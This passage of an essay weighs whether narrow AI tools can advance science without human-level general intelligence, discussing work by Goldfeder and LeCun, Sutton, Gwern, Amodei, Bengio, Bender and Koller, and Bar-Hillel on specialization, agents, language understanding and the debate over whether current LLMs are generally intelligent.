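*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, goes further and argues that generality is the wrong goal. LeCun is a pioneer of deep learning. The paper first argues that human intelligence is not general. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed, such as walking and recognising objects, so they find these things easy even though computers find them hard. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he seems good only in comparison with other people, since a program that plays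 far better is not especially difficult to write.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers the brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could in principle learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

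They may be right that people can't do everything, but that does little to support the claim that science can do without human-level intelligence. As most people use the term, human-level intelligence requires only the range that people have, and all science so far has come from people with that range. Calling human intelligence specialised doesn't show that a system with a much smaller range would be enough.

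The paper's mathematical argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that no method of learning or searching is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a system has to predict whether each of two untested compounds is toxic. If the four possible answers (both, neither, only the first, only the second) are equally likely, every method, including guessing, gets one compound right on average. A method can do better only by assuming something about the problem, for instance that compounds with similar structures tend to have similar effects.

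The theorem shows that a learning system needs assumptions, but these don't have to be specific to one field. Real problems are a small and orderly part of all possible problems, and an assumption like "similar things behave similarly" helps in chemistry, medicine and many other fields. A broad model can therefore do well on many real problems without contradicting the theorem.

A more practical argument is that energy and computing power are limited, so a system that uses them for one task should outperform one that divides them among many. Training on several tasks can also make a model worse at each of them when the tasks compete for its capacity, an effect called negative transfer. The paper adds that many large models use only some of their parameters for each query, and it interprets this as specialisation inside a system that looks general. But it acknowledges that training on several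 tasks can help when they have a common structure. For example, reading clinical trials and chemistry papers requires an understanding of English and statistics, which a model can learn once and use for both. Whether this benefit outweighs negative transfer probably depends on the field.

AlphaFold is the paper's best evidence, since DeepMind designed and trained it for a specific scientific task and it greatly improved the accuracy of protein structure prediction. It strongly supports the weak form of the claim and, unlike otto-SR, involves narrow training. But one success does not establish the strong form. Protein structure was an unusually suitable problem because it had a clear right answer and a large public collection of structures that experimenters had built up over decades, and many scientific questions have neither.

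Goldfeder and colleagues also discuss the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that depend on human expertise. They accept it, but distinguish between developers' knowledge of a field and a system's focus on it. Developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their structure, but the system could still benefit from working only on proteins.

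One of the paper's arguments against today's LLMs, that their errors build up as they write, has become less convincing. If the chance of a mistake at each step is e, the chance of completing n steps without one is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an average of one mistake per thousand steps, a system would complete 5,000 steps correctly less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system can't repair them. Agents that test and correct their own work don't fit this assumption, which helps to explain how the best models now complete long programming jobs.

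The paper proposes replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. The measure of progress would be how quickly it learns. This reintroduces generality, much as Drexler's service-building service does. Each finished skill may be specialised, but whatever acquires the skills has to work across nearly every useful field. The paper describes its definition as close to one by the AI researcher François Chollet, and objects mainly to his use of the word "general". The paper makes a reasonable argument for building specialists, but the system it proposes as the ultimate goal would be more capable than most definitions of AGI require.

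### Models as libraries and markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reach a similar conclusion from social science. They think large models should be compared with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know, rather than seen as minds in the making. A market price, for example, compresses a lot of information about supply and demand into one number. It leaves much out, but it is still useful because buyers can act on it without knowing how anyone makes the product. A large model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is, in effect, drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the model's answers during training.

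*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, is a precursor to this account. It argues that simple statistical models with a lot of data tend to beat elaborate models with less. Speech recognition and machine translation had advanced quickly partly because people already produced large numbers of transcripts and translations for their own purposes. On both accounts, much of the value comes from what people have already recorded, and a system can be very useful without understanding that record as a person would.

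The comparison suits research tools well. A library catalogue has no intelligence, yet few scholars would want to work without one. If large models make the scientific literature easier to search and recombine, they could matter a great deal even if they never become independent scientists. Farrell and colleagues suggest using large models to find connections between fields that no single person could see, or setting up debates between models that represent different perspectives.

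They also say that large models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new, which is often what a researcher cares about. They argue that cultural technologies depend on people who can observe the world, revise their beliefs and set new goals, because otherwise there would be nothing new to pass on. This supports the weak form of the claim, but it is compatible with the strong form only if human scientists continue to supply the new ideas and AI helps them use one another's work.

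The comparison does not establish a limit on what the models can do. Markets produce prices that no individual trader knew beforehand, so a technology that combines people's knowledge can also add to it. AI's recent successes in mathematics also show that a model that learns from human writing can do more than rearrange existing answers. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 follow-up by Farrell and Shalizi, still calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That may be right about the models' motives, but what they can discover is a separate question. The account also offers little support for narrow training, because even if a large model is no more of an agent than a library is, its developers train it as broadly as they can.

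### Small problems and other bottlenecks

Ross King, who proposed the scale of autonomy for AI in science, argues that a system doesn't need to know everything to solve a scientific problem, because the problem's scope is restricted. His robot Adam could investigate yeast genes without being able to hold a conversation or find its way around a city. Much of everyday science consists of problems like this, and the case for narrow training is strongest for them.

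But a limited problem can require broad knowledge, as Drexler's translation example shows. The question about walking and sleep was small too, yet appraising the trials took much wider knowledge. King's point also applies after someone has chosen and defined the problem, but noticing that a method from physics might solve a puzzle in biology requires some knowledge of both.

Javorsky's *AI vs Cancer* (2026) argues that data, trials and incentives limit cancer research more than intelligence does. If so, a far more intelligent system might achieve only a little more than a good narrow one. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including two years of reading, analysis and planning. A narrow tool that halved those two years would cut the total to nine. A general AI that did that work instantly would cut it to eight, because the trials would take as long as before.

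The argument supports the strong form of the claim by lowering expectations of general AI. It doesn't show that narrow tools achieve much, since the same bottlenecks limit them too. It also treats the bottlenecks as fixed, though greater intelligence might loosen them. If one candidate drug in ten succeeds, a company has to test ten on average for each success. A system that chose candidates well enough to raise the rate to one in five would halve the number of trials, which could matter more than any time saved on desk work. A narrow system might also be able to do this, if the right data existed. The argument therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from poor choices and how much from waiting for patients, data and money, which is an empirical question.

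### Broad knowledge without action

Scientist AI, the design by Bengio and colleagues for a system that would only answer questions, takes Drexler's translation example about as far as it can go. To find the probability of an answer y to a question x, given the data D, it would consider many theories T:

p(y|x, D) = Σ p(T|D) × p(y|x, T)

This has the same form as the formula for retrieval-augmented generation, with theories in place of passages. Suppose one theory of why walking helps sleep has a probability of 0.6 and implies a 90% chance that evening walks will work. A rival theory has a probability of 0.4 and implies a 20% chance. The overall probability that evening walks will work is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 90% and be overconfident. Researchers can also use the disagreement to choose which experiment to run, because a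 trial of evening walks would help them decide between the theories.

Bengio and colleagues want such a system to help scientists and to check other AI systems by estimating whether the actions those systems propose would cause harm. They accept that broad knowledge and strong reasoning are valuable, and their system may even need both at a superhuman level. If the system worked, it would be good evidence that science doesn't need autonomous agents, but not that science can do without general intelligence.

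Drexler suggests that people would lose little by keeping the decisions for themselves, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and long-term plans usually leave time to choose among them. This applies well to choosing a research programme but may not apply to smaller steps. The PaperQA2 tests showed that even a literature search can benefit from giving the system some freedom to act. A person could approve each new query, but that would lose much of the time saved, and that loss is one source of the economic pressure toward agents.

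## The view that general intelligence delivers the value

Economic pressure toward agents is one of four reasons to think narrow tools will supply only a small part of what AI can do for science. The others concern the links between research tasks, the history of machine learning, and whether today's LLMs lack general intelligence. The four arguments are largely independent and count against different parts of the claim that narrow AI can be useful without human-level intelligence.

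### One system for the whole job

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei says he expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops Claude, so he has a commercial interest in general-purpose models. He describes a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including inventing new methods and running experiments, either through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and millions of copies could work for days or weeks without supervision. Many biologists doubt that AI will change their field much, because they think it can analyse their data but can't give them more or better data, and Amodei replies that they are picturing the wrong kind of system.

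Automating the links between tasks can easily be worth more than automating the tasks themselves. A project might need twelve rounds of experiments, each with seven days in the laboratory, four days of analysis, and three days to choose and prepare the next experiment, for a total of 168 days. A tool that made the analysis instant would cut the total to 120 days. A system that also made the choices and preparation instant would cut it to 84, and if its choices were good enough to halve the number of rounds, the total would fall to 42. Instant analysis accounts for 48 of the 126 days saved, and the faster preparation and better, faster choices that link the tasks account for the other 78.

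But a system can supply these links without being general. The robots Adam and Eve both use the results of one experiment to choose the next, each within its own small area. A system needs breadth when a result unexpectedly bears on another field. If a yeast experiment suggested the cause of a human disease, Adam could not follow it up. The integration argument is therefore weak for projects confined to a well-defined problem and much stronger for others.

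Amodei thinks the projects that don't are the ones that matter most. By his estimate, biology makes about one major discovery a year, and these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. His examples include genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He thinks AI could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. If they account for exactly half of all progress, a narrow tool that doubled the pace of everything else would make total progress 1.5 times as fast, while a tenfold increase in major discoveries alone would make it 5.5 times as fast. If these figures are even roughly right, they count against the strong form of the claim for narrow AI.

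The figures are guesses, however, and the evidence that intelligence is what limits these discoveries is mixed. Amodei observes that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill but could also reflect the money and good students that a first success attracts. He adds that many discoveries could have come years earlier, and that biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing method. In the 1980s, though, they had found only a strange pattern of repeated DNA. Experiments first showed that it belonged to an immune system in 2007, and the editing method followed about five years later, so much of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to repurpose. Amodei's other example of delay is mRNA vaccines, a promising idea that the scientific community didn't support, and more intelligence might not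 have helped much with that.

Most of the discoveries on the list are also instruments with a single function. A DNA sequencer has no general intelligence, yet it changed biology because people used it for thousands of purposes. AlphaFold is similar, and Amodei himself cites it as a proof of principle while acknowledging that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Generally intelligent people had to invent these instruments, but defenders of narrow AI, such as Aguirre, already leave the inventing to human scientists.

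A narrow tool can also matter a great deal without doing anything new. BindCraft, for example, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. A participant in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* accepts that it mostly compresses work people could already do by brute-force computation, but considers compression on that scale "pretty transformative". The same speaker mentions recent work suggesting that such models can design proteins for receptors that an established laboratory method struggles with. Ubadah argues more modestly in *As we may think again* that automating even a fraction of scientists' literature review and data cleaning would free a lot of time for creative work.

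Developers are nevertheless trying to build something closer to Amodei's biologist. *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes Biomni, an agent from Stanford and several partners that works on genomics, immunology, pathology and other fields. Fortune (2026) reported that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were using Claude agents for analysis, annotation and coordination. This case is worth watching because coordination links tasks. But the report came from interviews announcing a partnership, and it is too early to say how much of any gain comes from the coordination.

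### The bitter lesson

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson, that methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws this conclusion from 70 years of AI research. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess. Two decades later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs based on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers stopped telling programs to look for edges and cylinders, and neural networks learned their own features.

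This happens because computing power keeps getting cheaper, and methods that search or learn can use the extra power to do more searching or learning. Expert knowledge built into a program helps at first, but it doesn't grow when the computer gets faster, and it tends to complicate the program in ways that make the extra power harder to use.

Sutton's essay uses "general" to describe a method that works on many problems, so it is not an argument for general-purpose models. Every system in his examples performed a single task, including the 1997 chess program, which could not play draughts. This fits the distinction Goldfeder and colleagues draw between developers' knowledge of a field and a system's focus on it. AlphaFold, for example, learned from data and outperformed decades of careful physical modelling.

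The lesson does count somewhat, if indirectly, against narrow training, because a learning method needs data as well as computing power. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to judge the quality of clinical trials and has 2,000 expert-rated trials. A larger model trained on those alone would soon memorise them, and more computing power would not help. A model that first learns from a vast amount of general text can use far more computing power, and may need only the 2,000 ratings to adapt what it has learned. On this reasoning, narrow training should do best where a field has plenty of data, as with protein structures, or can generate it, as in Go, but quality appraisal has neither advantage. This argument goes beyond what Sutton wrote, and only head-to-head comparisons can show how large the effect is.

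Sutton's argument applies more directly to hand-built workflows. In a tool like otto-SR, people decided that the system should screen first and then extract data, and which model should do each, so human knowledge about how to conduct a review is built into the software. Sutton's history suggests that a system that learned its own way of working would eventually do better. The PaperQA2 result is consistent with this, since an agent that chose its own steps beat a version with a fixed order, but it is only one comparison on one kind of question.

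Sutton's lesson is about what works eventually, and he says that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term. A tool that saves a review team months of work this year is useful even if something more general replaces it in three years, so the lesson does little to undermine the weak form of the claim.

Sutton would rather have AI that can discover as people do than AI that contains what people have discovered. That goal is reasonable for AI that does original science. But a systematic review summarizes what people have already discovered, and a system that contained all of those findings and could report them accurately would be very valuable.

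### Why tools might turn into agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only give answers will lose out to systems that act. Gwern was responding to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested Google Maps as a model for advanced AI. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car.

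Gwern's case is partly economic. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double its speed. The better the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the human partners mainly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

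This applies more to science when the work is fast. If an experiment takes a week, a scientist who spends an hour approving it adds about 0.6% to the time. If an agent runs a search every ten seconds, a person who spends a minute approving each one makes the work take seven times as long. Competition is therefore likely to remove people from literature searches long before it removes them from decisions about which experiments to run.

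Gwern also argues that freedom to act makes a system more intelligent, because the system can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest harmful dose of a compound among 1,024 evenly spaced doses, and every higher dose is also harmful. If the laboratory has to choose all its tests in advance, it needs about a thousand. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it needs only ten, because it can test the middle of the remaining range and discard half of it each time. In general, a fixed plan needs a number of tests proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error, while an adaptive plan needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). AlphaGo, for example, became as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in recorded human games. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, which let it choose its own positions to learn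 from.

Adaptive choice isn't always faster. The ten tests have to run one after another, while a laboratory with enough equipment could run the thousand at once. If each test takes a week, the adaptive plan takes ten weeks and the fixed plan takes one. The adaptive plan is far cheaper, but a researcher who needs results quickly might prefer the fixed one.

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so it can match any tool and sometimes beat it. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also compares only what the two systems can achieve, and Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. An institution accountable for an agent's mistakes would also have to supervise it.

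A more basic problem is that the argument concerns freedom to act and implies little about breadth. The method for finding the harmful dose, for example, is a few lines of code, and AlphaGo was highly autonomous but could only play Go. Many of Gwern's examples of useful "actions" also happen inside a computation, such as a neural network selecting which parts of its input to focus on. Today's LLMs all do this, and a system that does it can still be limited to answering questions. The argument is a serious challenge to people like Aguirre and Bengio, who want to limit what AI may do, but it leaves room for narrowly trained agents.

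Drexler accepted that agents would be useful. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he described them as products that provide particular services, and denied only that they were central to general capability. In reply to the economic argument, he says that competition gives companies little reason to hand over strategic decisions, even if it pushes them to automate everything else. He also argues that people can guide and monitor AI research without taking part in its fast inner loop. A scientist could, for instance, set a budget and a question in the morning and review the results in the evening. This would avoid most of the delay in Gwern's calculation, but it would not help if people no longer understood the work well enough to correct it, which the chess example suggests is the harder problem.

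Bengio's proposal for Scientist AI addresses the point about learning, because people can use disagreements between the system's theories to choose experiments. In the dose example, the system would choose each dose and a technician would test it, so the laboratory would still need only ten tests. The proposal therefore keeps most of the benefit of adaptive choice wherever the physical work is slow anyway. But the technology doesn't prevent anyone from connecting such a system to software that carries out its suggestions, and a competitor in a hurry would have a reason to do so. Whether people leave the last step to humans depends more on rules and incentives than on design.

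Deep research agents have become common since 2025, which supports Gwern's point that many people prefer a system that picks its own searches to one that waits for each query. But these agents mostly produce a report on one question, with limited time and computing power, and leave the reader to decide what to do about the answer. This is close to Drexler's definition of a service. Their popularity is also evidence of what people want to use, but only indirect evidence of whether the reports are better.

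Some recent evidence suggests that agents also need narrow tools. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several research agents, including Claude and Biomni, to fetch genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database that virologists use for surveillance and for designing diagnostic tests. Even the strongest agents were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When the team gave them a program written specifically to retrieve this data, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The agents' general ability helped them understand the request, but the reliability came from ordinary software with one function. This result fits a future in which general systems use many narrow ones better than a future in which they replace them.

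### Whether current models already have general intelligence

The remaining argument is about current rather than future AI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. If they are right, a research tool that runs on an LLM already uses human-level intelligence, so its success can't show that such intelligence is unnecessary.

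They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, under which a system must be able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It doesn't have to be perfect or resemble a human mind, or master every field, since no person does. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where the four worked on the Comment, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. In one such test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance in several fields, such as gold-medal results in olympiads, and the third is revolutionary scientific work. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and added that most people never reach the third. The AI proofs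 of later 2026 have strengthened the case for the third tier.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. People can't directly observe whether a student understands algebra, but if the student solves unfamiliar problems and can explain the steps, understanding is a better explanation than luck or memorised answers. Chen and colleagues think the same standard should apply to machines. A system might pass one exam because it had seen the questions, but that is a much weaker explanation for success at new problems in law, medicine, mathematics and programming.

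Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that the human and LLM cases are not alike. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon, and the concept of intelligence comes from it. Nobody fully understands what produces it, and there is no rival explanation of human thought. People built LLMs, however, and know that they work by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of what LLMs do, so there is no need to add intelligence. To establish that LLMs have general intelligence, they would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

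That standard seems too demanding. Every engineered system works by some physical mechanism, so none could meet it, yet Vannacci says artificial general intelligence is possible in principle. People might fail it too. If neuroscientists explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, they would have explained human intelligence, and few people would conclude that it didn't exist. "It predicts the next token" also describes what an LLM produces but doesn't explain how it gets a difficult answer right. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) argues that dismissing the models as mere next-token predictors needs further justification. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro sees a recurring pattern in which people concede that an unfamiliar kind of mind has performed well, then reclassify the performance as imitation.

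The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In principle, a large enough table of questions and answers could pass any text-based test without having any intelligence. So intelligence can't be defined by behaviour, though behaviour can still be evidence of it. An inference to the best explanation has to use everything known about the system, including how it came about. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that the shop also stocks good imitations. On this view, it isn't prejudice to require more evidence of intelligence from a computer than from a person.

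Maudlin is right that background knowledge counts, but not all of it counts against the models. No table could hold answers to every question a user might ask, and many of the problems that LLMs now solve had no known answer when developers trained the models. The more realistic rival explanation is that the models interpolate between examples in their training data. Commenters on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* disagree about this explanation. One thinks that LLMs only interpolate, but that people mostly do the same, even in science. Another points out that with data as complex as language, almost any new input lies outside the range of the examples, so nearly everything counts as extrapolation.

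Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, challenge the evidence that AGI has arrived. They argue that developers can train models on material that resembles the tests, and that similar answers can come from very different processes. They describe a comparison in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a serious problem for evidence synthesis, where stating how certain a conclusion is can be as important as the conclusion. It may not rule out general intelligence, though, because many people are also overconfident.

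More recent results count against two of their other points. They wrote that LLMs struggle with long chains of reasoning, but models now complete long programming jobs. They also wrote that the models' proofs of open problems mainly recombined existing techniques, but AI has since proved far more important theorems.

Several critics think that Chen and colleagues assume what they need to prove. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, holds that general intelligence plausibly requires the ability to form new goals and pursue them. The Comment replies that intelligence doesn't require autonomy and compares LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. The comparison illustrates the position but isn't an argument for it. Daniel Story notes on the same site that the Comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it a bias to count the human tasks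 that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" and suggests that the problem lies more in the question than in the answer.

The charge has some force, but it applies to both sides. The evidence is strong if intelligence is judged by what a system can do, but irrelevant if the right internal process is essential, so more test results won't settle the disagreement. The dispute is also partly about what to call the models. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* shows how old technology can be relabelled in hindsight by comparing current models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers far surpassed it.

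For the usefulness of narrow AI, the answer changes which evidence counts.

| Evidence | If current LLMs have human-level intelligence | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold and BindCraft | Supports the claim | Supports the claim |
| Keyword search, and classifiers like the one in ASReview | Supports the weak form | Supports the weak form |
| otto-SR, PaperQA2 and other LLM tools | Doesn't show that general intelligence is unnecessary | Shows that systems without it can be useful, but not that narrow training is enough |

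The weak form of the claim holds whether or not LLMs have general intelligence, because some useful tools contain no LLM. If Chen and colleagues are right that LLMs have it, however, the weak form loses most of its support from recent literature tools, and the strong form has to rest on a few successes like AlphaFold. Quattrociocchi and colleagues disagree with them and call current systems powerful and increasingly useful tools that lack general intelligence, which is almost exactly what the claim says is possible. If these critics are right, every important result from an LLM, including the proofs, is also evidence that science can go a long way without general intelligence.

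Researchers may be able to test the claim without settling the dispute. The Comment is about the leading models, while otto-SR runs on older and weaker ones, and even if the best LLMs have human-level intelligence, others may not. Researchers could run the same review tool on a series of models, some weaker and some more narrowly trained, and measure where review quality drops. The tests of PaperQA2 with weaker models did this for model strength. A comparable test for breadth of training would need a model similar in size and quality to a general one but trained mostly on scientific text.

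## The view that automated synthesis is worth less than it appears

Supporters of narrow AI and of general intelligence mostly agree that a machine able to read and combine the scientific literature would be valuable. Some sceptics doubt this because they think language models don't understand what they read. Others think science might gain little even from a machine that read perfectly, because scientists would understand less, because science isn't slowed by a shortage of papers and summaries, or because the literature itself is biased.

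### Form and meaning

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the written form of language can't learn what the words mean. For them, meaning connects words to something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to get across. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how each person replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in one person's place, and it handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

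A literature tool might use the word "dropout" without knowing what it refers to, as the octopus does with "bear". It could write a good paragraph about an ordinary trial but fail on one that went wrong in an unusual way.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the argument convincing under some but not all common definitions of meaning, and adds that the argument predicts little about models that learn from more than text. Developers now also train the leading models on people's judgements of their answers, and often on images.

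Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn a related idea into mathematics. They split the uncertainty about a speaker's intended meaning M, given an utterance U, into two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U, C) + I(M; C|U)

The first part is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context C. The second is the ambiguity that the context can resolve but the words alone can't. The larger the total, the lower the limit on how often any system can recover the meaning from the words alone, however much text its developers use. For example, if a sentence is equally likely to be about "you" or "her", no system can be right more than half the time.

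They tested this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, as in "Have chewing gum?", and a fifth of the lines lacked one. They calculated that a system given only a single line could identify the intended pronoun at most about 93% of the time. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise chose "I" was right 85% of the time, and six models with up to 14 billion parameters did little better.

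This limit applies to people too, since a person who saw only the subtitle would also have to guess. It also matters less for research papers than for conversation. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, and a model that reads a whole paper has the equivalent. Scientists also write for readers who were never in their laboratory. But they leave out what everyone in their field knows, and a reviewer who has run trials can fill some of these gaps.

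Experiments suggest that models can learn more from text than Bender and Koller expected. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a small model on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the resulting grids, but never the steps in between. After training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks. They then trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to identify the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle, and the best of them was about 82% accurate. To check whether the classifiers were working out the robot's movements themselves from a record of the commands, the researchers trained new ones to interpret the commands according to different, made-up rules, and these did worse.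 The model therefore seems to have tracked what the programs do.

Bender and Koller would say the model had more than form, because the starting and finishing grids connect the programs to something outside them. But a clinical trial report similarly pairs what researchers did with what happened afterwards. If such pairing counts as partial grounding, much of the scientific literature provides it.

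Other results are mixed. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) found that researchers can often match a language model's representations to those of an image model without any captioned pictures. This suggests that text preserves some of the structure of the visible world. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) found that models of about 400 million parameters learned the meaning of phrases like "not to mention", but much later in training than the grammar. Models trained on about as much text as a person encounters fell clearly short on both the grammar and the meaning.

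A review team needs to know whether the tool extracts the right numbers and detects flaws in trials, and it can test that without a theory of meaning. The argument that the tool doesn't understand what it reads is useful mainly because it suggests looking for failures in cases that differ from anything people have written about. It has little force against human reviewers, who have direct experience of things like walking and sleeping badly. It would also have little force against a human-level AI. If a system matched people at every cognitive task, someone could still deny that it understood anything, but this would no longer predict any mistakes.

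### The box in the pen

Sixty years earlier, the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a similar argument about translation. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asks how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy called John, who has been looking for his toy box and has just found it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages use different words for the two. The argument then runs as follows:

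- Every competent reader knows at once that John's box is in a playpen.
- Nothing in the grammar or the neighbouring words settles this. Readers know it because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are.
- A computer doesn't have this knowledge, and no dictionary supplies it.
- So no program can reliably choose the right word.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, suggested that a computer could resolve any ambiguity by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already understand the text. He also showed that associating "pen" with words like "inkstand" isn't enough, because that rule gives the right meaning in "The pen was in the inkstand" but the wrong one in "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains the same words.

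Bar-Hillel's colleagues proposed giving the computer the missing facts. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know too many facts to list. Someone who knows a room has eight chairs also knows it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end, and infers these facts when needed. He knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same. Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

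Machine translation became useful anyway. The statistical systems that Halevy, Norvig and Pereira praised had no encyclopedia and made many mistakes, but they were good enough for someone who wanted the gist of a foreign web page. This doesn't contradict Bar-Hillel. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey that contained his demonstration, he accepted that lower quality is satisfactory in very many situations. Where quality mattered, he recommended that a person edit the machine's output.

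Examples like his remained difficult for decades. *CRoW* (2023), a set of tests of common sense in practical tasks, includes mistranslations for which people had to name the everyday knowledge each error violates. Today's leading models have no difficulty with John's toy box and translate scientific prose very well. They have learned much of the universal encyclopedia from their training text, without anyone listing the facts, and they can also make inferences like the one about the chairs.

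Bar-Hillel therefore seems to have been right that excellent translation takes broad knowledge of the world, but wrong that a machine could never have it. The early statistical systems were useful without such knowledge, which supports the weak form of the claim about narrow AI. But the later improvement came with very broad training, so it is poor evidence that narrow training is enough. It also doesn't show whether a model that has learned the size of a playpen from text understands the word "playpen" as a parent does.

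His warning about fluent errors has held up better. Some researchers wanted programs to choose the most common translation when several were possible, producing smooth text that was right about 95% of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous because readers would have few clues that a sentence was wrong. He preferred rougher output that gave the editor several possible translations. A review tool that followed his advice would show both possible sample sizes when a paper was unclear, instead of entering the more likely one in the table.

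He also warned against assuming that the last part of a job is as easy as the first. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible meanings, only 3⁴ = 81 translations remain. Those four words may be the ones that take real knowledge, even though the job looks nearly finished. Similarly, quality appraisal may take knowledge that screening doesn't.

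Human experts make errors too, and Bar-Hillel compared machines with an average qualified translator, not a perfect one. A human-level AI would have the knowledge his example requires, so his main objection wouldn't apply to it. It could still make fluent mistakes, though.

### Illusions of understanding

Even if a tool understands the papers, the scientists who use it may understand less than they think. Messeri and Crockett (2024) make this argument in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, based on a survey of what scientists hope AI will do, in which they find four imagined roles for it.

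| Role | Stage of research | What scientists hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Designing a study | Searches and summarises the literature, and suggests hypotheses |
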